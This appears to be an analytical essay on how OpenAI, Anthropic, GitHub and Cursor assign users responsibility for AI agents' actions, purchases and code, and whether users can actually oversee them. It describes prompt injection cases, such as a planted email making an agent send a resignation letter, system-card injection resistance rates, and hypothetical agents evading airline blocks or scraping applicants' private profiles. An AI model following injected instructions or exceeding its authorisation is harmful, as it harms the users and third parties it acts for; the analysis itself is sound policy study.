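OpenAI chose what lawyers call a standard rather than a rule. A speed limit is a rule, and drivers can check it against the dial, but they may find out what a standard such as "reasonable care" required only after an accident. It is probably appropriate for a user to let a dot sort newsletters with an occasional glance, but probably not to let it send a court a letter the user hasn't read. Most tasks fall somewhere in between.

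A standard is justified here because no one could write a separate rule for every task that an agent can do with 4,000 apps. It also favors OpenAI in a dispute. After a dot has caused a loss, it is easy to argue that the user should have reviewed its work more, since more review would usually have prevented the loss. It is also unclear whether anyone can properly review an agent whose selling point is that it works while they are away.

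OpenAI's design choices are better evidence of the risks it expected than this clause is. When a dot does background research on its own initiative, it uses tools that can read but not change anything, and users must always do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password (Keverenge). Users can write Custom Rules that block an action or require approval for it, and they can watch and redirect work in progress. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

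These limits make dots less useful, and OpenAI was competing with Muse, so it had a reason to leave them out. A company confident that its agent would never make an unwanted change would have had less need for read-only research. Another possible explanation is that users might find it creepy when an agent rearranges their files unasked, even if it does so perfectly. Still, a read-only mode is stronger evidence of the risks OpenAI expected than the word "appropriate", because a read-only mode wouldn't come from a lawyer's template.

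### Purchases

The third part of the section covers money. Users must have permission to use any payment method they give a dot, and they are responsible for transactions made for them. They must also give "appropriate purchase guidance", monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider, not to OpenAI.

On November 13, 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, a way for agents to pay, and updated its Service terms. The current section refers anyone who pays through Wallet to a separate contract. OpenAI presumably added that sentence in the same update. The general duties are older. ConductAtlas had already recorded users' liability for transactions on September 30, about six weeks before OpenAI introduced its own payment system, although dots could order food from the start if the user approved.

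*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an agent makes a purchase. The user adds a card once. Before the agent buys something, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. OpenAI records what the user allowed. The payment network then issues a token, a stand-in card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card's details.

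The token protects against theft of the card number, and the approval step protects against prompt injection and mistakes. If a web page tricks a dot into ordering ten televisions, the user sees ten televisions on the approval screen. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet that requires a security check for every purchase. Cardholders keep their card's protection for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

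The record also makes it hard for a user who approved the wrong pair of shoes to tell the bank that the charge was unauthorized, because it shows that the user agreed to buy them. That seems fair while a person looks at each order. But Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A record of that approval would show only that the user once agreed to spend, say, $300 a month on household goods.

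In the current version of Wallet, "purchase guidance" is almost redundant because the user can decline a bad order, but it becomes important once nobody sees the order in advance. So the contract already includes a duty suited to a more independent product than the one OpenAI sells, although it also covers other ways of paying, such as a card saved in a shop's account.

### Did the 2025 limits give way?

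OpenAI's 2025 page is guidance, while section 14 is part of a contract, so a rule missing from one may be in another document. Section 14 contains no minimum age, no rule on investments and no list of sensitive decisions, but this does not establish that OpenAI replaced specific bans with a vague duty of oversight.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* restricted dots at launch to eligible users aged 18 and older, and in December 2026 its *Getting started with your dot* still gave that minimum for people on the personal Pro and Plus plans.

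The limit on sensitive decisions probably still applies too. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI presented that limit as an application of its usage policies, which cover all its services. Davidson and colleagues found that those policies still had special requirements for high-stakes uses in November 2025. A landlord who lets a dot reject tenants by itself may therefore be violating the policies, even though section 14 doesn't mention housing.

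It is less clear whether OpenAI still prohibits automated investing. The guidance was still online in July 2026, but it names only ChatGPT agent and Operator, an earlier product. In a separate section of the Service terms, on its financial plugins, OpenAI states that it gives no investment advice, that the output is for information only, and that users "remain responsible for decisions". That section doesn't prohibit users from automating trades. Someone who asked a dot to buy shares every Monday might be breaking a rule that OpenAI still applies to all its agents, or doing something it no longer objects to.

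So the broad duty came on top of specific limits, at least two of which probably still apply. OpenAI relaxed access to dots over these months. At launch, dots were unavailable to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and companies on the Enterprise plan had to switch them on. From November 18, they were on by default for eligible Enterprise customers unless an administrator opted out. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to the Plus plan worldwide and to the European countries it had left out, as *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced.

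In September, a company had dots only if someone there had decided it should. By late November the default had changed, so an employee could create one without any such decision, and the company would presumably still be responsible for what the dot did. OpenAI didn't need to change section 14 for this to happen.

### Anthropic's "Actions"

Anthropic's consumer contract, in force since October 8, 2025, shows what the drafting account predicts. Anthropic added "Actions" to sentences written for text. For example, it tells users to confirm the "accuracy" of Actions as well as outputs. This makes sense for an answer about the boiling point of ethanol but is odd for a deleted folder, because an action isn't accurate or inaccurate and the user can confirm the deletion only after it has happened.

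The definition of Actions is broad enough to cover agents that didn't exist when Anthropic wrote it, because the actions it names are only examples. It would cover both a spreadsheet macro and an always-on agent running a small business. Users also promise that directing Claude to take Actions won't break the law or Anthropic's rules.

But Anthropic's definition of Actions covers only things done on the user's behalf and "based on your Inputs". If an attacker's hidden text on a web page makes Claude send an email, the user can argue that the email was based on the attacker's input. Anthropic would probably reply that the user submitted the page by asking Claude to read it. OpenAI's section on dots has the same gap, and neither company has closed it, although doing so would take only a few words.

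Anthropic specifically bars consumers from relying on "Actions" to buy or sell securities, and explains in the same clause that it "is not a broker-dealer or a registered investment adviser". That reason concerns financial regulation. If OpenAI limited automated trading in 2025 for the same reason, we can infer little from that limit about whether OpenAI thought its agent would trade badly.

Anthropic treats businesses differently. Its usage policy lists personalized recommendations to buy or sell an investment as a high-risk use, allowed if a qualified person reviews them before the client relies on them. An adviser with a business account can therefore use Claude for work that the consumer contract doesn't let a subscriber use it for when managing his own savings, though both may be using the same model.

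### From examples of misuse to responsibility for agents

In 2025 Anthropic also began to give examples of how its usage policy applied to agents, grouped under surveillance, harmful content, large-scale abuse and unauthorized access to systems. Nearly all are old kinds of misconduct that agents make faster, such as manipulating online polls or overloading a server.

A few clauses could only have come from thinking about agents. Anthropic forbids people to use an agent to get into someone else's account with that person's "stored credentials". On a shared family computer, a browser agent may find a brother's saved bank login, which a chatbot that only writes text couldn't use. Whoever wrote this example had either seen the problem or pictured a browser agent at work, which wasn't necessary to write "Actions".

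Anthropic promised to add examples as agents develop, but its list covers only deliberate misuse. The usage policy that took effect in November 2026 goes further by making users responsible for ensuring that the agents they "build or deploy" follow the policy, including what those agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems".

This matters most for businesses, whose contract doesn't use the term "Actions". The sentence also seems to cover agents that break a rule without anyone intending it. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to find out more about 200 job applicants, and the agent builds profiles from their private social media accounts. The recruiter didn't ask for that but was required to prevent it. Read strictly, the sentence allows Anthropic to suspend the recruiter for an unauthorized action by Anthropic's own model.

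In practice, Anthropic would probably be lenient with a customer who reported the problem and fixed it. The sentence may be there mainly to stop people from blaming the agent for spam or hacking they wanted all along. That need is real because an outsider often can't tell intended misuse from an agent's mistake, and the policy doesn't distinguish them either.

Users' responsibility for their agents can extend to the rules of other websites. Anthropic forbids conduct that circumvents "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". In November 2026 United Airlines announced that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon was already stopping them from buying on its site, according to Constantin. The banks Schwab and JPMorgan were also blocking agents. If a user tells Claude to get the cheapest flight by any means and the agent finds a way around an airline's block, the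 user could breach Anthropic's policy without having read the airline's terms. OpenAI only warns users that third-party terms may apply to purchases.

### Equipment that can hurt people

For physical equipment, Anthropic gave up general wording almost entirely. The 2026 policy lists six kinds of high-risk action:

- moving through space that people share, as a car, drone or mobile robot does;
- applying enough force to injure someone, for example with a press or a hoist;
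- controlling dangerous energy or materials, such as high voltage or toxic chemicals;
- acting on the human body, from adjusting a drug dose to moving a surgical instrument;
- controlling safety systems, including fire suppression and locks that could trap a person;
- running industrial processes in which a fault could injure workers or the public, even indirectly through food poisoning.

Anthropic's requirements apply when equipment acts on the model's output "without human approval", so whether they apply depends partly on the degree of autonomy. The user then needs the stop control, the safe state for a lost connection and the independent limits already mentioned.

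Anthropic requires more human review when Claude helps make decisions about people than when it controls a robot. If Claude recommends rejecting a loan, a qualified person has to review the recommendation before the bank acts on it. Nobody has to approve each movement of a robot arm, even though the arm can break someone's ribs. An arm may need several commands a second, and a person who had to approve them all would soon do so without looking. A stop button and a fixed limit on force are more realistic protection.

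The rules sensibly exclude household devices that work within the manufacturer's limits and could cause at most "discomfort or inconvenience", so connecting Claude to a smart thermostat is fine. A robot lawnmower probably isn't exempt, because it has blades. Its owner would need somebody qualified to watch it, which few owners are likely to know.

Anthropic also relaxes its review requirement for decisions where a mistake wouldn't hurt the individual. An insurer can let Claude approve clinician-ordered treatment without human review, but a person must check a refusal first. Anthropic's policy spells out this distinction, which a thoughtful user might also infer from OpenAI's requirement of "appropriate" oversight.

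These clauses are among the best candidates for showing what a provider believes, because a company that trusted its model completely wouldn't need a separate controller to limit how hard a machine can push. Anthropic also tells users to consider "prompt injection or manipulation" when they connect Claude to hardware, so it expects that an attacker might succeed.

The rules may instead reflect ordinary machine safety practice. Engineers have put emergency stops and independent limits on industrial machines for decades, because any controller can fail, including one with no AI in it. An engineer asked to draft rules for robots would have included both without reading any tests of Claude. So while the rules show that Anthropic doesn't regard Claude as an exception to ordinary machine safety, they don't show that it has seen Claude injure anyone or come close to doing so.

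### The clauses side by side

The table lists each provider's main clauses in date order. It covers different kinds of document, so a duty missing from one row may appear in another document.

| Provider and product | Autonomy | Date | Who answers for actions | Oversight required | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | Carries out tasks the user sets | Guidance of July 2025 | Left to the contracts | Human involvement in sensitive decisions | No automated investment transactions |
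| OpenAI: dots | Work between conversations and can suggest tasks | Terms logged September 2026 | The user | "Appropriate" to the task; review of actions and messages | User responsible; must monitor accounts and report errors |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Wallet, through dots | Agent pays after approval | Launched November 2026 | The user, under the dots clause | Approval and security check for each purchase | Stand-in card number; card's dispute protection remains |
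| Anthropic: Claude for consumers | Any action taken for the user | Contract of October 2025 | The user, for all "Actions" | Independent confirmation | No reliance on Claude to buy or sell securities |
| Anthropic: agents that users build or deploy | Act through tools, browsers and connected systems | Policy of November 2026 | The user, for compliance with the policy | Qualified review of high-risk advice and decisions | Unauthorized or fraudulent transactions forbidden in the agent examples |
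| Anthropic: physical equipment | Acts without human approval | Policy of November 2026 | The user must put the controls in place | A qualified person able to stop it; limits independent of the model | No specific rule |

The column on who is responsible for actions barely changes from row to row. It would probably be similar for chatbots, since all six services that Pandit and colleagues studied, including Gemini and Copilot, already made users liable for what the model wrote. Extending that responsibility to what the model does is a small change, which a provider could make without forming any new view of its agents.

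The oversight column varies much more, and autonomy alone doesn't explain the variation. Dots are more independent than ChatGPT agent, but their terms state the duty less precisely. Anthropic's most precise duties apply to equipment, where a mistake can kill someone. Both providers seem to write more specific duties when they can name the harm in advance, which is very difficult for an assistant meant to "handle everything".

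### One clause for products not yet built

A defender of the drafting account can accept most of this and still argue that an unchanged clause doesn't show that the provider has overlooked new risks. Lawyers know that products change faster than contracts, so they write clauses to last. "Actions" covers whatever Claude becomes able to do later, and "related agentic features" covers those OpenAI has yet to launch. On this view, a clause that stays the same while the agent improves is well drafted.

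That argument is a good reply to anyone who treats old wording as a sign of complacency, but it doesn't explain as well why some wording changed. If a broad clause had been enough, OpenAI could have kept its rule for connected apps instead of adding duties to oversee agents and monitor accounts, and Anthropic could have relied on its general ban on causing harm instead of writing a technical specification for robots. A defender of the old wording could answer that OpenAI's lawyers were filling a gap, since the rule for apps covered only actions the user takes. On that account, the contract changed with the product, but only where the product created a legal problem.

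That answer works well for OpenAI's clause on responsibility but less well for Anthropic's controls on equipment. A lawyer who wanted only to protect the company would have made users responsible for every injury and added nothing else. Telling users how to prevent injuries is extra work, and it gives an injured person's lawyer a list of precautions that Anthropic thought necessary.

A durable clause that makes users responsible for an agent's purchases can also expose them to more risk as the agent gains autonomy, which its author may not have intended. Suppose an agent makes 20 purchases a month at $50 each and gets 2% of them wrong, which comes to $20 of mistakes a month. If the user approves each purchase and catches nine mistakes in ten, she bears $2 a month. If she stops approving purchases and catches no mistakes in time, she bears the full $20, less whatever she can return. Her risk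 has grown tenfold, although the clause is the same and the agent is no less reliable.

Comparing versions of a text therefore can't settle whether providers are moving risk onto users, because a change in the product can shift risk even when the wording stays the same. OpenAI's plan to let people hand over purchases entirely will provide a useful test. If the company keeps section 14 as it is when it drops the approval step, users will be responsible for orders they never saw, under wording that OpenAI first published when its agents still asked for approval before buying. If it offers to cover purchases outside the limits a user has set, that would be a new kind of clause, and OpenAI would have to estimate how often its agents exceed those limits before deciding whether it could afford the coverage.

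## Whether users can carry out the duties placed on them

Making someone responsible for checking an agent's work is reasonable if they can check it. Otherwise, the duty mainly determines who bears the loss when something goes wrong, as the risk-transfer account predicts. Coding tools are a good test case because programmers already have procedures for reviewing one another's changes and software that records each step.

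### What the terms ask for

Treude compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, including Copilot, Cursor, Claude and ChatGPT, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read them independently, sorted the clauses by subject and discussed unclear cases until they agreed. Providers generally gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for ensuring it was correct and legal, however much of the work the agent had done by itself. Under such terms, a programmer whose agent rewrites forty files unsupervised has the same responsibility as one who accepts a single suggested line.

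Treude thinks placing these duties on users made sense while a person supervised closely. It assumes that users can validate the output, which gets harder as the agent does more. The study analyzes contracts, so it doesn't test that assumption, and it gives no figure for how often the two researchers agreed at first. The documents are also uneven. The only one for Amazon's CodeWhisperer is a 2023 service level agreement, which normally covers uptime.

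Pandit and colleagues found that the terms of six consumer chatbots made users liable for both inputs and outputs, but neither explained how to meet that responsibility nor linked to an explanation. All six contracts let the provider suspend or close an account over a violation, but none specified which violations led to which penalty. All except Google's banned jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and reverse engineering. A user who experiments to learn what makes the model produce forbidden content, in order to avoid it, may therefore break the contract.

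Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities "unworkable". That seems too strong for ordinary chat, where a user can read an answer before acting on it. They also left out guidance outside the contract, such as Anthropic's help page on agents, so some users can get more help than the finding suggests. But their argument fits agents better than chatbots, because an agent may act before anyone has read its output.

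### Reviewing 200 actions a day

Suppose an always-on agent takes 200 actions a day, such as sending emails, moving files and booking appointments. If the user spends two minutes properly reviewing each one, opening the message or file and checking what the agent did, reviewing everything would take 6 hours 40 minutes a day, which is nearly a full-time job.

The obvious solution is to review only the actions that an automatic check flags as risky. As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 2% of them, or four, wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes she looks at. If the check flags 20 actions a day, including three of the four mistakes, the user would have 180 fewer actions to review each day but would catch an average of 2.7 mistakes instead of 3.6.

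| What the user reviews | Time per day | Mistakes caught in 30 days | Mistakes missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | 120 |
| Flagged actions | 40 minutes | 81 | 39 |
| Every action | 6 hours 40 minutes | 108 | 12 |

Reviewing only flagged actions takes 90% less time than full review and catches three-quarters as many mistakes. Catching the other 27 mistakes would take six more hours a day, or 180 hours over the month, which is 6 hours 40 minutes per mistake. If the user values her time at $30 an hour, each one costs her $200 to find. She would be right not to look for them unless they usually do more than $200 of damage.

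OpenAI requires oversight "appropriate" to the task, which probably allows her to review selectively. Anthropic's consumer contract tells users to confirm Actions independently before relying on them, which comes closer to requiring full review. But under both contracts she is responsible for what the agent does, whether or not she was careless. She will therefore bear the loss from 39 mistakes a month even if she reviews as much as she sensibly should.

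Mistakes that a check doesn't flag may also be worse than average, because a check is most likely to miss a mistake that looks routine. If an attacker changes the account number before an agent pays a supplier's monthly invoice, the payment still looks much like last month's. If the same model runs both the agent and the check, it may misread the invoice twice. Actions that each look fine can also be harmful together, as when an agent accepts six reasonable invitations for the same afternoon.

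A user could try to catch these mistakes by also reviewing ten random unflagged actions a day, which takes 20 minutes. In this example she would find only one or two of the 30 unflagged mistakes each month. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how many mistakes the check misses, and she would need several months of it to make that estimate with any confidence.

The time needed to review an action won't always be two minutes. Filing a newsletter takes a second to verify, and an email to a lawyer might take ten minutes. The more serious problem is that the number of actions can grow beyond what the user has time to review. At two minutes each, reviewing 2,000 actions a day would take nearly 67 hours.

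### What happens when software does the review

In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) followed Treude's suggestion that researchers connect responsibility to particular steps in software work. Their September version uses 121 archived items, 107 of them distinct documents. They consist of product documentation for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), pages on GitHub's own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

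They divided the work into nine events:

1. assigning the task
2. producing and approving a plan
3. writing the change
4. opening a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can inspect
5. running automated checks
6. review
7. approval
8. merging the change into the main code
9. deployment

For each event, they recorded who may act, who acted, who has to check, who bears the consequences and what record remains. None of the 18 policy documents mentions any of these events in its software sense. The contracts refer to "output" in general, so a user can't learn from them whether to check the agent's plan, the pull request, the finished program or all three.

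A second person repeated part of the coding without seeing the first set of answers. The two coders agreed on 12 of 13 decisions about whether a control forces a check, and on 11 of 12 about whether a person performs it. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. Kappa is about 0.81 for the first set of decisions, where chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement, and 0.75 for the second.

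Those scores are good, but the samples are very small, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.44 to 1.00 and from 0.28 to 1.00. Both disagreements concerned the same GitHub rule, which the second coder couldn't find in the archive because the archived address had returned an error page. The study later retrieved the correct page. The scores cover only the classification of controls. Only one person analyzed the contracts and the two cases that Farrag and Saber emphasize most.

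In the first case, Cursor's terms of August 2026 make users "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with," the use of any suggestion. Cursor also offers PR Routing & Approval, which scores the risk of each pull request and can approve those below a threshold. Once the customer has set that threshold, the software evaluates each low-risk change and records an approval, but the terms still make the user responsible for the evaluation.

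Farrag and Saber don't think this is a legal contradiction, since people can usually delegate a task and remain responsible for it. Cursor also warns that the product doesn't replace a full code review, and it withholds approval when an AI reviewer reports a problem that needs human attention. Farrag and Saber object that the approval looks the same whether a person studied the change or software scored it, so nobody can tell from the record whether the user did what the contract required.

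Cursor isn't alone in this. On September 1, 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code review approve changes, an option that is off by default. For features that run code without manual review, Cursor's contract sets a duty that seems more practical. Users must ensure that "appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring" are in place. A team can set up tests and monitoring once and maintain them, which is much easier than judging every suggestion, but the general duty still applies.

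### No record of the check

Farrag and Saber found no documented record, for any of the four tools at any of the nine events, that the user had carried out the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or only commented, or what they looked at. GitHub keeps these entries for only 180 days.

In practice the gap is probably narrower, because a pull request's page ordinarily shows who approved it, though not whether they read the code. One of GitHub's better controls has the same limitation. When Copilot's agent opens a pull request, GitHub by default won't run certain automated workflows until someone with write access clicks a button to approve them, but that person can click without reading the code.

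The claim about missing records also calls for some caution. Farrag and Saber originally made eight claims that a vendor's documentation didn't mention something, and five failed when other readers checked them. Those readers also checked the pages behind the claim about missing records, and it held up, but it is the same kind of claim. Even if the documentation doesn't mention a record, the tool might keep one.

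Data from actual projects is roughly consistent with the finding. Peralta and colleagues, whose work Farrag and Saber cite, inspected by hand 717 of 9,799 pull requests that agents had written and people had reviewed. Among those merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Reviewers may read code without leaving a visible trace, so these figures don't measure how carefully they worked.

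Reviewers left thin records even before agents existed. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 code review comments at Microsoft and found that only 14% concerned defects, far fewer than concerned improvements to the code. A reader couldn't have told from those reviews what the reviewers had checked. Agents have increased the amount of work to check, and in products like Cursor's, a change can now be approved without a human judging that particular change.

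On the risk-transfer account, duties to check mainly help providers refuse claims. The lack of a record of users' checks counts against this, because a provider would find it as hard to prove that a user didn't review a change as a careful user would to prove that she did. Providers have little need for that proof, since their disclaimers and liability caps apply whether or not a user was careful. The duty to check may therefore add little to their protection.

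### Two sets of terms for Copilot

In the second case, GitHub's documentation describes a Copilot agent that writes changes and opens pull requests, but its terms for individuals, in force since April 2026, describe only AI features that take input and generate output. Those terms make the user responsible for reviewing, testing and validating output before using it.

Farrag and Saber also compared GitHub's contracts with one another. They searched for 21 words and phrases that might express a duty to check output, and found nine of them in the terms for individuals. They found no such duty in the three documents they searched that cover large customers on volume licences. One of those documents makes customers solely responsible for agents they create, but this doesn't cover Copilot's own agent.

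Consumers and business customers can use the same Copilot agent, so GitHub's view of its reliability can't explain why their terms differ. Drafting conventions might, since consumer contracts often spell out duties that business customers' lawyers would take for granted. But Farrag and Saber found six of the 21 terms in Anthropic's consumer contract and six in its commercial one, so not every provider follows that convention. Sourcegraph, another coding company, makes business customers "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use" in a document shorter than GitHub's.

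The duty to check may simply be in Microsoft's product terms. GitHub's agreement refers large customers to those terms, but Farrag and Saber didn't retrieve them. Large customers may also have this duty under general law, even if no contract mentions it.

If the difference is real, GitHub puts the explicit duty on the customers least able to perform it. A bank can assign five engineers to review what its agents write, while a freelancer has to do it herself. If a project requires approvals, GitHub also doesn't let the person who asked Copilot for a change count as the approver. This is a sensible way to get a second opinion, but someone working alone has nobody to provide one.

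### When the reviewer has to be qualified

Anthropic's rule on high-risk advice and decisions is more specific about review, stating which uses need it, who must do it and when. The rule began in 2023 as a requirement for businesses and has changed in every version since.

| Policy | Who must comply | What needs review | Who reviews | Who is responsible for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Businesses giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice | Any content they provide to those consumers | A qualified professional in the field | The business |
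| June 2024 | Anyone using Claude in seven high-risk areas | Advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affect individuals | A qualified professional in the field | The business |
| November 2026 | Anyone using Claude to make a recommendation in eleven high-risk areas | Advice before delivery, and recommendations before someone acts on them | A person with suitable training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one | The reviewer |

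In 2024 Anthropic added insurance, employment, housing, education and automated publishing to the original subjects. In August 2025 it announced that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. It called this a clarification and said that more companies were using Claude. The change made sense for a bank that uses Claude to advise another bank. Its effect was less clear for an employer using Claude to rank its own staff, since they aren't consumers in that situation.

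The Anthropic policy now in force lists promotions, shifts, pay and discipline among the decisions that need review. It covers eleven areas, up from seven in 2024, partly because Anthropic split old ones, such as employment and housing. But it also names public benefits, access to healthcare and immigration status, none of which had its own heading in 2024.

Other changes narrowed the rule, which doesn't cover general information, internal drafts, or a fixed formula that leaves Claude nothing to judge about the person. Some decisions wholly in a person's favor don't need review either. If an insurer uses Claude on 1,000 requests for treatment that clinicians have ordered and fully approves 900, its staff need to review only the other 100. This is a better way to save time than a risk score, because the insurer knows which requests were not fully approved and doesn't have to rely on a model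 to predict its own mistakes.

Anthropic slightly relaxed the credentials it requires of reviewers, from a "qualified professional" to a person with relevant training or experience, but it made the review requirement stricter. The reviewer must "meaningfully review" the recommendation and have the authority to change it, which rules out someone who can only approve it. Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully" or set a minimum time for the review.

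If a company has Claude rank 500 job applicants and interviews ten, someone qualified has to review the rejection of the other 490. At two minutes each, that takes more than 16 hours. The company chose to automate the decision, and it can hire a reviewer or consider fewer applicants. A private user whose agent takes 200 actions a day has fewer options for managing the review.

This rule fits the providers' account fairly well. It mainly protects patients, tenants and job applicants, who never accepted Anthropic's terms. Like the controls on physical equipment, it requires more than a company would need if it only wanted to shift liability.

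The last column of the table shows a more worrying change. The 2023 and 2024 policies made the business responsible for accuracy, while the current one makes the qualified person responsible. A nurse whose employer has her review 300 recommendations in a shift could be blamed for the one she got wrong. Farrag and Saber discuss a similar risk using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. The policy can't settle the nurse's legal liability, which depends on employment and professional law. Anthropic may only have meant that a person must make the final judgment, but it could have made the employer responsible too.

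The rule also seems to leave out people who ask Claude about themselves. It is worded to cover advice that someone provides or delivers to an individual, so a subscriber who asks whether her rash is serious probably doesn't need to have a doctor review the answer first. She has only the general duty to confirm the answer independently, although she may be the person least able to do so.

### What users control

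Providers can reply that the user is often best placed to prevent a mistake. She knows that a folder holds the last copy of her wedding photographs, or that her brother and her boss are both called Daniel, and a provider with millions of customers can't. She also decides which accounts the agent can reach. OpenAI's page on the safety of dots describes users as setting goals and defining what dots can do on their own, and its launch announcement includes a section called "You're always in control".

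*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument. Burgess starts from the idea that independent actors can make promises only about their own behavior. The recipient of an offer decides whether to accept it, so responsibility moves down the chain towards the recipient. The language model is responsible for how it responds to a request, the agent software for acting on the response, and the agent's owner for using the agent at all. Accepting the terms makes the user responsible for safe use, except for serious bugs, even though Burgess admits that people often agree with "only half a thought".

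That argument works best when one party supplies the model, another supplies the agent software, and the user can refuse what they offer. With dots, OpenAI supplies the model, the software and the computer they run on, so by Burgess's own reasoning OpenAI makes several of the choices that come before the user's. The user of an always-on agent may also hear about an action only after it has happened, when she can no longer refuse it. Burgess does allow that a provider's negligence could shift the blame.

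The practical version of the reply is stronger, because some controls greatly reduce the work of supervision. Suppose that ten of the agent's 200 daily actions spend money, delete something or contact a stranger. A user who sets a Custom Rule requiring her approval for these actions spends 20 minutes a day reviewing them, and she sees the actions most likely to cause serious harm before the agent takes them. She relies on the software to detect a payment or a deletion, not on a model to detect its own mistakes.

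A user who doesn't set such a rule has less reason to complain about a purchase she didn't want. This counts against the risk-transfer account, which predicts that users can't carry out many of their duties. Users can set limits much more easily than they can review everything. But a rule covers only the dangers its author thought of. It wouldn't stop an agent from attaching the wrong salary spreadsheet to a routine email to a colleague.

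Some limits are also less reliable than they look. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model reviews actions instead of the user. By default, it blocks some actions, including merging a pull request that no person has approved, until the user approves a retry. According to Farrag and Saber, Anthropic warns in its documentation that limits a user has stated in conversation can disappear when the software shortens the conversation to save space. A user may have set an appropriate limit by telling the agent never to touch the billing system, and not know that the instruction is gone.

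Many of the stronger controls are optional. Farrag and Saber classified 18 ways of checking an agent's work, 15 of which pause the work until the check happens. Customers can switch 13 of those 15 on or off, or may be able to get around them. GitHub calls its permission prompt a key safety mechanism for agents that run on a user's own machine, but it also describes an "autopilot" mode in which the user grants full permission in advance. Users have good reason to want this mode, because approving every command defeats much of the purpose of having an agent. When a user turns the prompts off, GitHub shares responsibility with the user because it built that option.

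Logs also help, because a user who can see what the agent did may be able to reverse a mistake, complain to a shop or stop the same thing from happening again. Treude recommends going further, with tools that trace finished code back to the agent's actions and the requests behind them. These would help after a failure and also shorten reviews, because the reviewer wouldn't have to reconstruct what the agent was trying to do.

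Farrag and Saber also suggest changing the contracts so that providers name each mode in which the product approves work or acts without confirmation, and state what the user must do in that mode. In the terms for its approval product, for example, Cursor could ask customers to choose a risk threshold, test it on old changes and review a sample of approvals every month. A small team could do all of that in an afternoon and keep a record of it.

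## Whether terms and system cards describe the same risks

Knowing how often an agent goes wrong would help users decide how closely to watch it. Providers publish some of these rates in system cards, but none in the terms that users accept. The terms should at least name the risks that testers find if the providers' account is right, and leave those risks with users if the risk-transfer account is right.

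Six risks cover most of what can go wrong: wrong output, user misuse, prompt injection, unauthorized model actions, false reports by a model about its own work, and loss of data or money. These risks overlap. For example, a prompt injection can lead to a stolen file or an unwanted payment.

### ChatGPT agent in 2025

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI published both the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* and its guidance for users of ChatGPT agent. The card covers three risks specific to the product: prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, and harmful requests.

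| Risk | Does the guidance name it? | Who bears it? | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | No | Left to the contracts | Named and measured: 7.9% wrong on short factual questions |
| User misuse | Yes | The user must follow the policies | Named and measured: refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks |
| Prompt injection | No | Left to the contracts | Named and measured: resisted 67% to 99.5% of attacks, depending on the test |
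| Unauthorized model action | No | Left to the contracts | Named and measured: asked for confirmation 91% of the time |
| False reports about its work | No | Left to the contracts | Not among the product risks |
| Loss of data or money | Only through a limit on automated investing | Left to the contracts | Named and measured: no mistaken sharing of sensitive data in 8 manual tests |

Terms and system cards overlap mainly on misuse, where they complement each other. OpenAI's guidance limits automated investing, and the company also trained the agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. In tests, the agent still carried out about one in nine of these tasks, while Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, had refused 98% when it ran on the o3 model. A written rule gives OpenAI something to enforce when the training fails.

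Prompt injection was a bigger weakness, and the guidance didn't warn users about it. The agent ignored 99.5% of malicious instructions on artificial web pages that it read as text. It did worse on attacks modeled on ones OpenAI's testers had devised for its visual browser. It resisted 78% of these attacks when the attacker wanted information already in the conversation, and 67% when the agent would have had to fetch the information first. The tests left out OpenAI's filters and monitors, so the finished product presumably failed less often.

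OpenAI responded mostly through the product's design. At launch it turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, restricted what the agent could download through its command line, and made the agent pause on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, when the user looked away. An always-on agent can't use that last protection because it has to work while the user is elsewhere.

### OpenAI's warnings before dots

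Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that the attack "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". An agent may follow instructions on a malicious page that an ordinary browser would only display.

eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an attack that used a planted email. When the user later gave the agent a routine job, writing an out-of-office reply, it came across the email in her inbox and sent her chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained Atlas against attacks of this kind, but conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

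In December 2025, OpenAI was advising people to protect against prompt injection by giving agents specific instructions instead of broad access, Fortune reported. Nine months later, its contract for dots required users to provide "clear instructions and appropriate limits". The advice had apparently become a contractual duty, though the contract didn't give the reason for it. The wording is general enough that a lawyer could have written it without drawing on the advice.

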